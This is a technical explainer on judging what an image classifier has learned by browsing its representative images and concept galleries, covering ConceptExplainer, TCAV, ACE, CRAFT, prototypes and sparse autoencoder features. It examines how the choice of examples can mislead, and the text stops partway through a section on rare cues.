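# Checking whether an image classifier has learned a class by browsing its representative images and concepts

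## What people do when they browse a class

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on a large collection of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for telling a zebra from a horse. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones supplied. The finished network gives answers without reasons, so people who depend on it often want to know what it has learned about a particular label.

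To check whether an image classifier has learned a class, a person can open a tool that shows many images of that class beside the visual patterns the network supposedly uses to recognise it, scan them, and decide. This informal browsing check takes minutes and requires no programming. Its usefulness depends on how much a person can infer from looking at the images and patterns.

### Zebras, stripes and savannah

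A *class* is one of the labels that a classifier can give. ImageNet-1k, the best-known dataset for training and testing classifiers, has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 "validation" images for testing (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). The class "zebra" consists of the images with that label, and is distinct from the visual category, which is what people mean by the word. Each image in a class is an *instance*.

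A neural network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *concept* is a visual pattern that some method extracts from these activations and displays as a set of images or image patches. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a widely used version, in which a concept is a direction in a layer's activations, such as the one that separates photos of striped things from random photos. A newer method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations using a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird classifier, where one such feature might indicate blue plumage.

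Tools usually give each concept a *concept importance score*, which estimates how much the concept contributes to the prediction of a class. They also display *representative images* of the class or concept, selected by a rule such as highest confidence or closeness to the centre of a cluster. They often show the *top-activating images*, which are the images in the dataset that activate a concept most strongly.

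Suppose every zebra photo in a dataset shows a striped animal on dry grass. A classifier could score equally well on these photos by following the rule "stripes on a horse-shaped body" or the rule "large animal on savannah". Savannah is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the category. Relying on such a cue is called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

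A researcher can tell the two rules apart with an *intervention*, which means changing the image or the activations inside the network and seeing whether the prediction changes. For example, they could paste the zebra onto a city street. Researchers who study inspection methods sometimes add a *planted cue*, a spurious feature such as a watermark on every zebra, to the training images so that they know in advance what is wrong with the model.

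Real classifiers seldom follow only one rule. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) scored six concepts for the zebra class in a network trained on ImageNet. The network relied mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, but grassy fields and savannah also counted in favour of "zebra".

### The ConceptExplainer study

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest record of people browsing a class in this way. Earlier interactive tools for viewing what a classifier detects included *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which maps a network's important neurons and the connections among them. Huang and colleagues designed their system for people with no background in AI and demonstrated it on GoogleNet, a 22-layer network that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

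ConceptExplainer shows a map of classes on the left of the screen, a map of concepts on the right, and details of whatever the user selects in a central panel. Clicking on a class name lists its concepts in descending order of importance score, one per row, each with five representative patches and a plus sign that loads more. Huang and colleagues designed this list to help users judge whether the network relies on sensible concepts. For example, a user who finds "grassland" where "stripes" should be may suspect that the network gives too much weight to the background.

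The instance matrix, a grid of coloured cells, sits beside the list. Each row is a concept from the list and each column is an image, and a cell's colour shows how much that concept influenced the prediction for that image. A tick or a cross above each column marks the prediction as right or wrong. The columns run from the most confident correct prediction on the left to the most confident mistake on the right, so a user who starts at the left and stops early sees only correct predictions made with high confidence. Clicking on a column opens the image with its concept patches outlined, along with the dataset's label, the network's prediction and a chart of concept influences.

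Huang and colleagues tried the system on ten people, nine graduate students of computer science and one data analyst. None had expertise in deep learning and none had heard of concept-based explanations. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average. After a period of training, each participant worked through three set tasks while thinking aloud:

- inspect the concepts of two classes, one that GoogleNet classifies well (zebra, for instance) and one that it classifies badly (seashore, for instance), and say which concepts are comprehensible and which make sense;
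- compare two classes that the network tends to confuse, such as police van and ambulance;
- find what seven vehicle classes have in common, and reason about what the network has and has not learned about vehicles.

Participants then explored freely for at least ten minutes and filled in a survey with seven-point ratings.

During the free exploration, several participants tabbed quickly through the instances of a class to judge whether the model "understood" it. They formed a rough idea of the kinds of image in the class and used that to interpret the concepts on the list. Huang and colleagues had not designed the system for this use, which they called "fact-checking".

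Nobody had told the participants to make this check, though the session had primed them for it. The first task had asked them which concepts made sense. The researchers also had a suggestion ready for anyone who asked for guidance, which was to check whether the network was "working sensibly" on classes it handles well, and one participant did ask. The observation is therefore good evidence that people make this check naturally when they have such a tool, though we can infer little from it about how often they do so elsewhere.

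The term "fact-checking" also overstates what the study measured. Huang and colleagues collected usability ratings and comments, but they didn't score whether participants judged a class correctly, and they had no list of GoogleNet's known flaws to score against. The ratings were mostly favourable, and some participants sounded very sure of their conclusions. One liked the ranked list because "I can immediately see what the neural network learned about the class". Another objected that "it doesn't make sense that top concepts are background patches", the kind of suspicion the list was meant to raise. Others struggled with concepts whose patches had no visible theme, or wondered why the network had misclassified images whose concepts pointed strongly towards the right class, which the interface could not explain.

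### Three questions in one glance

"Does the model understand zebras?" sounds like a single question. Someone who answers it by browsing is answering three:

- Do the dataset's images match the class name?
- Does the model use the features that define the category?
- Will the model classify unfamiliar images correctly?

A person can check whether the images match the class name without using the model, because the answer depends only on the dataset. Even ImageNet has mismatches. Its makers gathered pictures from the web and asked crowd workers only to confirm that the named object was present, without offering similar classes as alternatives. Kisel and colleagues found that the validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks, and that 34 of the 50 for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the latest and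 most thorough relabelling, estimates that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong. It also reports that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Browsing is a good way to find out what a class contains. Before labelling any images, Volkov and colleagues' annotators looked through each class in a grid, wrote a working definition and proposed a new name if the old one misrepresented the pictures. But trained annotators kept finding awkward cases long after that first pass, and the team had to revise its guidelines repeatedly. Viewers also need to know what the class should look like. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists check ImageNet's wild animals. Only two of the 50 validation images for "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, were correct. Nearly all the others showed domestic ferrets photographed indoors, and someone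 who cannot tell the species apart would not notice the mistake.

The pictures are limited evidence of whether the model uses the defining features. A gallery of correctly labelled zebras on grassland shows stripes and savannah together, so the model could be relying on either. The list of concepts is better evidence because it comes from the network's own activations, but a pattern can activate part of a network without much effect on its answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that top-activating images can look coherent without establishing that a feature influences the model's behaviour. Stevens and colleagues conclude that observation can suggest a hypothesis, but only a controlled intervention can test it. Reliance on the wrong features is a realistic concern, since *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022)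 showed that for some ImageNet classes, a spurious feature alone was enough to trigger the prediction.

Browsing a class doesn't show how the classifier performs on unfamiliar images, because those images are not on the screen. Schrouff and colleagues tested how well people can predict this performance. They gave 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners sample training images of zebras and a few of the network's predictions, then asked them to guess whether the network would classify each of 40 pictures from the internet as a zebra. People with only this information guessed right 69% of the time. A second group also saw class-level concept scores, in a display much like ConceptExplainer's ranked list, and guessed right 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82% only in a group that also received concept scores for each picture.

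That last figure is less encouraging for browsing than it may seem, because computing concept scores for a new picture requires running the network on it, which already gives its answer. Experienced people misjudged about a third of the network's answers even after looking at the training images and reading an account of what it relies on. This does not prove class-level explanations useless, because Schrouff and colleagues had picked many borderline pictures, including a cross between a donkey and a zebra, and thought the task might not be a fair test of such explanations.

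A model can do well on one question and badly on another, because labels, inner workings and future pictures can vary independently. In the dataset where every zebra stands on grassland, all the labels are right. A classifier that has learned to respond to grassland is using the wrong feature, but it will still name zebras correctly in new photos from the same plains. The flaw shows only when it is given a photo of something like a zebra in a snowy zoo or a cow on the savannah.

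Current image classifiers rely partly on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the object from ImageNet photos and filled in the gap. Six representative models still predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. They also pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds. Accuracy fell in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least related backgrounds, although the models still relied mainly on the object. Someone browsing the zebra class could therefore be right that a model uses stripes, even if the model misclassifies zebras that appear against unusual backgrounds.

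A model can use the right features and still give the wrong answer. When Bersch and colleagues looked more closely at one model, they found errors in which many patches of the image favoured the correct object but the final prediction was a different one. Bad labels can also make a good model look poor. If the dataset labels a picture of a tiger as "tiger cat", a correct prediction of "tiger" counts as an error.

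### Why people browse anyway

Browsing is still a reasonable way to examine a class. It is quick, and ConceptExplainer's participants could do it within an hour and a half of first hearing about concepts. People don't need to know how a network works, only what the class should look like. Interventions take more work because someone has to decide which edits to try and then edit the images or activations.

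Browsing also works without a hypothesis, which is probably its best feature. To test for a concept with the 2017 method, an analyst first has to name it and collect examples, so an analyst who never thinks of savannah won't test for it. Participants in Schrouff and colleagues' study noticed this problem and questioned whether the six chosen concepts covered everything that mattered. Automated audits have a similar limit when they compare a model against expectations that people have written down beforehand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that makes such comparisons at scale with no human in the loop. This saves a lot of manual inspection, but someone still has to specify what the model should know.

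*Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026) describes exploratory analysis as suited to situations where neither the relevant patterns nor the target of the analysis is known at the start. In its study, 20 people explored 100 computer-generated images of workers in various occupations. They mostly built their descriptions from what they saw, noting particular features first and grouping them afterwards. Someone browsing the zebra class can do the same, and may notice "lots of waterholes" or "never from behind", which a checklist written in advance would be unlikely to include.

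Browsing can reveal unexpected features. Stevens and colleagues manually inspected top-activating images and noticed that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, had a feature for Brazil. It responded to the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. A feature in another model, DINOv2, also responded to the Brazilian pictures and at first seemed to represent Brazil, but when the researchers looked at the ImageNet images that activated it most, they found lamps.

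Users who favour browsing mostly say that it helps them understand, but their reports need careful interpretation. *EUCA* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with 1,150 laypeople on an online drawing-and-guessing platform. Those who saw examples similar to their own drawing felt that they understood the AI better and rated it as more capable. Examples that exposed the system's limits did not reliably have that effect. Practitioners who inspect models professionally can be warier. In interviews for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), one practitioner described a team that uploads groups of images to a shared web page and discusses the explanations together. An interviewee complained that someone may call the model's behaviour good or bad based on some examples, but "there is no ground one can say the cases represent a real pattern".

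## How the images and concepts on the screen are chosen

How the software picks the examples on a screen partly determines whether they represent a real pattern. By default, ConceptExplainer analyses 50 images of a class, although ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class. It turns them into at most ten concepts and shows five patches of each, so a user who looks at every row sees at most 50 image patches.

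Huang and colleagues built this display from two published methods. ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) finds the concepts, and TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores them. Other tools replace one or both steps and choose their examples differently.

### Finding concepts with ACE

TCAV came first, and it relied on users to supply examples of each concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed ACE to take the examples from the class itself. ConceptExplainer runs it in four steps:

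1. Sample 50 images that carry the class label.
2. Cut each image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The software does this three times, aiming for 15 large segments, then 50 medium ones, then 80 small ones.
3. Resize each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
4. Sort the segments into ten clusters according to how similar their activations are. Each cluster is a candidate concept.

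Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments. The three sizes let ACE find textures, parts and whole objects. In a zebra photo, a small segment might contain a few stripes, and a large one might contain the whole animal or a stretch of grass.

The clustering algorithm, k-means, places ten centres among the segments and assigns every segment to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Segments end up in the same cluster if the network responds to them similarly. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that distances between activations in a network's late layers track how similar two pictures look to people. They acknowledged that the match is imperfect, so some clusters have no theme a person can see.

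The original version of ACE made 25 clusters, kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and dropped clusters whose segments came from just one or a few photos. Otherwise, a single photo full of grass could produce enough similar segments to form a "grass" concept, even if grass were rare in the class. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they kept these rules.

Removing outliers makes a concept easier to read, but it also makes the network's groupings look more uniform than they are. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to spot the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent after outliers are removed, but ACE had already discarded the images that might have confused people.

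The choice of layer also affects the result. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects, so the same zebra photos could produce a "stripes" concept at one layer and a "zebra's head" concept at another. ConceptExplainer's users can change the layer, the number of clusters and the other settings, but the participants in the study mostly saw the default results.

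### Scoring concepts with TCAV

A cluster of stripy segments shows that the network groups stripes together. To estimate whether stripes affect the answer "zebra", TCAV uses a direction in the network's activations that represents stripes. The software finds this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of the stripy segments from those of random images. The direction is at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the stripy side.

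TCAV then takes each image of the class and calculates what would happen to the class score if the image's activations moved a tiny distance along that arrow. (The class score, or logit, is the raw number that the network later converts into a confidence.) The answer is a directional derivative, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* calls the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

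Here *f(x)* stands for the activations of image *x* at the chosen layer, *h* for the rest of the network up to the class score, and *v* for the concept direction. A positive *S* means that a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score for this image. The TCAV score is the share of class images for which *S* is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class images}}$$

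Suppose the class has 50 zebra photos and moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra score in 41 of them. The TCAV score is then 41/50, or 0.82. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and ConceptExplainer colours concepts above 0.5 as positive influences and concepts below it as negative ones.

The score counts signs and ignores size. The three invented concepts below all raise the zebra score in 41 photos and lower it in nine:

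| Concept | Sensitivity in 41 photos | Sensitivity in 9 photos | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +2.0 | −0.1 | 0.82 | +1.62 |
| Dry grass | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.82 | +0.006 |
| Sky | +0.1 | −2.0 | 0.82 | −0.28 |

ConceptExplainer would rank these concepts equally, although stripes matter hundreds of times more than dry grass, and sky lowers the zebra score on average. A fourth concept that raised the zebra score very slightly in all 50 photos would score 1.0 and rank first.

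This design uses the share of positive signs because, as Schrouff and colleagues explain, that share always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the scale of the derivatives isn't known in advance. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* notes that a measure could also take size into account. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes one that averages the sensitivities, as in the last column of the table.

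TCAV's ranking is still useful. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it on 1,000 validation images by adding and removing each concept's segments. Adding the five highest-ranked concepts was enough to recover roughly 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The top-ranked concepts therefore tend to matter to the network's predictions, but the numbers beside them don't show how much each one matters.

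### Filtering and ranking the list

Any set of images produces a concept direction, even a meaningless set. TCAV guards against this by fitting the direction many times, each time against a different batch of random images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* typically used 500 runs. A statistical test (a two-sided t-test) then checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. ConceptExplainer uses 20 runs per concept, averages their scores for display and removes concepts that fail the test. (Huang and colleagues print the threshold as "p > 0.01", presumably a slip for "p < 0.01".)

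The test measures consistency, so a weak concept can pass it. With 20 runs, the test statistic has to exceed about 2.9:

- Stripes average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The statistic is (0.82 − 0.5) / (0.05 / √20), or about 29, and the concept stays.
- A jumble of unrelated patches averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The statistic is about 1.1, and the concept goes.
- Dry grass averages 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The statistic is about 4.5, and the concept stays, although its score is lower than the jumble's.

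Concepts that reliably score below 0.5 also pass the filter, which is why some rows in ConceptExplainer show negative influences. Huang and colleagues extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, or about 8.5 per class. If every class started with ten clusters, the filter removed about 15% of them.

Huang and colleagues call the five patches in each row "representative" but don't say how they selected them. The method matters because five patches from the middle of a cluster would make the concept look more uniform than five chosen from it at random.

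Near-duplicate concepts can also fill the top of the list. Ghorbani and colleagues found a class with separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. In Huang and colleagues' demonstration, the three highest-ranked zebra concepts were all stripe patterns. Someone who reads only the first few rows could conclude that the network uses only stripes, when the clustering has just divided stripes into several groups.

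*FastCAV* (2025) introduced a faster way to calculate concept directions and found that it gave similar explanations when used in TCAV and ACE.

### CRAFT and the LENS website

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, changed every stage of this process, starting with the choice of images. CRAFT collects the images that the network *predicts* to be zebras, whatever their labels, so it includes horses mistaken for zebras and leaves out zebras mistaken for horses. Fel and colleagues wanted to explain the model's behaviour instead of the labellers', and they warned that using only correct predictions could hide biases and failures. Their approach is useful for finding out what triggers the answer "zebra", but less useful for finding out why the network misses some zebras, because it leaves those images out.

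CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops from the images. ACE has to fill the space around an irregular segment with grey, which can affect the activations. Crops avoid this problem, and training for most modern networks includes crops.

To find concepts, CRAFT arranges the crops' activations in a large table *A*, with one row per crop, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx U W^{T}, \quad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

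Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a crop contains. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Because no number can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. A crop's row might combine a lot of "stripes" with a little "grass", whereas ACE has to put each segment in exactly one cluster. CRAFT illustrates a concept with the crops that contain the most of it.

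If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops that contain the most of the concept. Fel and colleagues tested this with 37 laypeople, who had to find the odd one out among five crops from the same class. They succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts. These figures can't be compared directly with the 99% for ACE because the tasks were too different.

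CRAFT's importance score takes size into account. The software multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the rest of the network. It does this many times and records how much the class score varies. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed:

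$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Y* is the class score, and *M* with the subscript *~i* stands for the random multipliers of every concept except *i*. If a network's zebra score is three times the stripes multiplier plus the grass multiplier, stripes account for 9/10 of the score's variance and grass for 1/10, because variance grows with the square of these weights. TCAV would give both concepts the maximum score of 1.0, because more of either always raises the zebra score.

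Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on more than 100,000 images. Removing concepts in Sobol order reduced the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order, so the Sobol ranking better identified which concepts the network relied on. The procedure intervenes on the network's activations, but it can only test concepts that the factorisation has found.

Anyone can browse CRAFT's explanations of a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, on the LENS Project website. Each ImageNet class has a page showing its ten most important concepts. Each concept is represented by a synthetic image, which an algorithm creates by adjusting the pixels until they strongly activate the concept. Clicking on the image shows the crops of real photos that align most with the concept, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023).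 The page also lists similar concepts from other classes, which can help explain a wrong prediction.

The site's example is espresso, for which the network uses black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. The site calls the handle a bias. *VITAL* (2025) lists CRAFT's top five concepts for "rabbit" as face, ear, fur, grass and surface, with grass in a similar role to the handle. People choose these names after looking at the crops, so a different viewer might call the grass concept "lawn" or "green".

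The LENS site and the 2023 paper describe concept importance differently. According to the site, a concept with an importance of 30% contributes 30% of the summed class scores for the images that the network assigns to the class. According to the paper, the importance scores come from Sobol indices, which measure contributions to variance. In the two-concept example above, stripes contribute 75% of the sum at full strength but 90% of the variance. Both measures rank the concepts in the same order in that example, but a user should be cautious about reading "30%" as a literal share of the summed scores.

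### Prototypes of a class

ACE and CRAFT group pieces of images, while prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) group whole images by the concepts that mattered for each prediction. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed PCX in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) to show that a network may recognise the same class in several ways.

PCX treats each neuron in a layer as a concept. For every training image in the class, it works backwards through the network from the class score, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each image a list of *relevance* scores, one per neuron. A neuron that detects grass may be active in every zebra photo, but it receives a high relevance score only in photos where it contributed to the answer "zebra".

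The software then looks for clusters in these lists using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the class as several overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. Each centre is a *prototype*. A prototype is a list of numbers, so PCX displays the training image closest to it. The flamingo class, for instance, has different prototypes for birds photographed from different distances and angles.

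Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance works better than activation for this purpose. They fitted eight prototypes to images from eight related animal classes, such as different cats, and checked whether new images were matched to the right prototype. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of matches were correct with relevance scores, compared with only 25% to 42% with average activations, so relevance captures more of what distinguishes one class from another.

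The user chooses the number of prototypes. With only one, a class that contains both close-ups and distant herds gets a single picture near the average. More prototypes show more variety, but they also change more when fitted to different subsets of the data. In one ImageNet class, a group of unusual images got its own prototype only after Dreyer and colleagues raised the number. PCX can partly compensate by measuring how far each image lies from the usual patterns, so a user can ask for the outliers directly. These measurements become unstable when a class has few images.

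### Sparse autoencoder features

Many recent classifiers are *vision transformers*, which divide an image into a grid of small square patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. Researchers now commonly inspect these networks with sparse autoencoders. The popular "TopK" version converts a patch's activations into scores for thousands of features, sets all but the few highest scores to zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the rest. Limiting the number of active features encourages each one to represent something specific.

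The results look much like the rows in ConceptExplainer. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) shows the three most active features for an image, marks the patches where they are active, and adds five reference images from ImageNet for each feature. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) interprets features by what their top-activating images have in common. For example, the images for one feature all showed animals with white throats and black eyes.

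These galleries differ from ConceptExplainer's in two ways that matter for a browsing check. The dictionary of features covers the whole dataset, so the gallery for a feature that is active in zebra photos may also contain tigers or deckchairs. The gallery also has no score for how important the feature is to the class, so that score has to be calculated separately.

When a feature has a separate activation for each patch, ranking whole images also requires a way to combine those activations into one score. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of averaging over all positions and then taking the five highest-scoring images. Gemma 3, one of the models studied, has 4,096 positions per image. An image where the feature has an activation of 40 at one position and zero elsewhere scores about 0.01, while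 an image where it has an activation of 0.5 at 1,000 positions and zero elsewhere scores about 0.12. The gallery therefore favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, even if the feature responds most strongly to small details.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes another problem, which its researchers found while labelling about 6,600 features by hand. Features in the early layers often respond to only a few patches in an image, sometimes just one, so viewers learn almost nothing from five whole photos. For example, one feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits neatly inside a patch. A viewer shown whole photos of, say, a window, a book and a building would be unlikely to guess this. The researchers found the features much easier to interpret after adding close-ups of the most active patches and the class labels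 of the images. They report this as an observation and did not measure the improvement separately.

Hiding the surroundings can also prevent a viewer from naming the wrong thing. Ferrando and colleagues asked AI models to describe features from their top-activating images, then compared the answers with descriptions obtained by artificially activating each feature while the model processed a blank image. They examined the 300 features where the two methods differed most. When one model was given whole images with the active regions highlighted, it described an apparent background feature as an animal in 42% of cases. For example, it described a feature for branches as "bird perched on a branch". Covering all the inactive patches reduced the figure to 6%. The error rate is probably lower across all features, since these 300 were chosen for disagreement, and people may not make the same mistakes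 as an AI model.

Close-ups can also mislead, because a vision transformer mixes information across the whole image and the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the parts of the image that caused them. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches their method identified into an image restored the feature's activation more effectively than inserting the patches where it was most active.

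### What each selection rule leaves out

Most of these displays rely on one of four rules for choosing examples, or on a combination of them.

| Rule | Where it appears | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | The left end of ConceptExplainer's instance matrix | Images that the network classifies correctly and easily | Doubtful cases and mistakes, unless the user scrolls on |
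| Strongest activation | Crops in CRAFT and LENS; most sparse autoencoder galleries | The pattern at its clearest | Weaker responses, which may have a different cause |
| Closest to a cluster centre | ACE's tidied clusters; PCX's prototypes | A typical member of each group | Outliers, small groups and the variety within a group |
| Random draw | The examples in Ghorbani and colleagues' figures | Ordinary variation in whatever set the software draws from | Rare cases, if the sample is small |

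The rules often operate one after another. ACE first reduced each cluster to the 40 segments nearest its centre. Ghorbani and colleagues then illustrated each concept with three segments drawn at random from those 40, so the three were not a random sample of the original cluster. With four concepts per class, readers saw 12 of about 7,250 segments. To judge what a gallery represents, a viewer needs to know every step that removed images, including those before the final draw.

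The most common rule is to show the images that activate a feature most strongly. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that nearly every method for interpreting features relies on images that produce a large response. It gives the example of a supposed "banana" feature that also responds to ducks' bills. If bananas produce the strongest responses, the top-ranked images show only bananas and the name looks correct.

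Images from further down the ranking can correct this impression. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows a case where the strongest-activating images gave no sign of a known bias in the model, while images with mid-range activations revealed it. Images from the bottom of the ranking can show what suppresses a feature. A tool could include all of these by adding a few rows to its gallery, since it already has to calculate every image's activation to find the highest ones.

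## What a set of examples can and cannot show in principle

Adding lower-ranked images would make a gallery more representative. But it would not help a viewer tell whether the classifier relies on a cue that appears in almost every image of the class, and it might not help if the cue appears in very few.

### Two classifiers with the same gallery

One hypothetical classifier outputs "zebra" whenever it detects stripes, and another does so whenever it detects savannah. Of the 100 images labelled "zebra" in the dataset, 98 show a striped animal on savannah. One of the other two shows a zebra in a snowy zoo, and the other shows a zebra on savannah with mud hiding its stripes.

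| Images | Stripes classifier | Savannah classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 98 striped zebras on savannah | Zebra | Zebra |
| 1 zebra in a snowy zoo | Zebra | Something else |
| 1 muddy zebra on savannah | Something else | Zebra |

Each classifier gets 99 of the 100 images right. If the tool shows only the images and their labels, the two galleries are identical, because people assigned the labels. If the tool also shows predictions, the viewer can tell the classifiers apart, but only by finding one of the two unusual images. A random sample of 20 images would include at least one of them 36% of the time. The viewer would then have to recognise a single mistake as a clue, though it could easily pass for an ordinary error.

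Many other images would distinguish the classifiers, but they aren't on the zebra page. For example, the savannah classifier would classify a wildebeest on dry grass as a zebra. The photo is labelled "wildebeest", so a gallery of images labelled "zebra" leaves it out. A tool that collects images by predicted class, as CRAFT does, would include it.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained networks on simple figures whose colour, shape and size always varied together, so any one of these cues was enough to classify every training image. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. For example, if "small", "triangular" and "blue" had belonged to three different classes in training, the label a network gave a small blue triangle showed which cue it used. All three types of network they tested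 relied mainly on colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a general way to diagnose a model, in which the mismatched images are labelled once for each cue and the model's answers are compared with each set of labels to see which fits.

A viewer also has to think of the right cue. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photos of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggested that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

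### What the list of concepts adds

A perfect list of concepts would distinguish the two zebra classifiers even if all 100 images contained both cues, because stripes would be at the top of one list and savannah at the top of the other. This is the main advantage of showing concepts beside the images. However, concept methods also learn from images, and they can confuse cues that usually appear together.

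TCAV's formula shows how this happens. Suppose the activations of the savannah classifier have just two dimensions, one for stripes and one for savannah, and its zebra score depends only on the second. The gradient of the score is then (0, 1). An analyst fits a "stripes" direction using whole photos of striped animals, most of which also show savannah, and gets (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The conceptual sensitivity is:

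$$S(x) = (0, 1) \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = 0.6$$

The derivative along the stripes direction is positive for every image, so stripes get the maximum TCAV score of 1.0 from a classifier that ignores them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concepts entangled and warns that the score for one concept then includes the effect of another without the analyst knowing. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives a real example from a dataset of celebrity faces, where the directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both often appear in pictures of men.

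ACE reduces this problem by cutting images into segments. This can separate a striped flank from the grass behind it, but not cues that occupy the same pixels, such as the stripes and their black-and-white colouring.

Entanglement can also cause false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope-lens artifacts, so it could not have learned to associate the artifact with melanoma. They then examined it with images in which the artifact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations, assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, and two versions of the concept-vector method also assigned it substantial importance. The artifact was present in the activations because it was visible in the images.

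Their own method, ICON, assigned the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers. It scores all the concepts together, and each concept's score counts only the variation in the activations that stronger concepts don't explain. This makes false alarms rarer, but someone still has to list the concepts and label a few hundred images with them. Rane and colleagues also recommend testing whatever ICON finds, because the method is only observational.

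Sparse autoencoder features have similar problems. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that are active in nearly the same places in nearly the same images. One represents whether a pattern is present, and the other represents how dense it is. The difference became visible when the researchers altered each feature and reconstructed the image.

Besides the "roaring face" feature, Han and colleagues found a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of background, although a frowning face together with spilled pills activated it. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model. The share that were most active away from the content that activated them was highest in a late layer, at about 14%. Most features were therefore active roughly where a viewer would expect, but a viewer can't tell from the highlighted patches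 alone which ones are exceptions.

### Rare cues and small samples

Suppose 2% of the images in a class contain a spurious cue, such as a watermark. The chance that a random image lacks it is 0.98, so the chance that 20 random images all lack it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times. The chance of seeing the cue at least once is therefore:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

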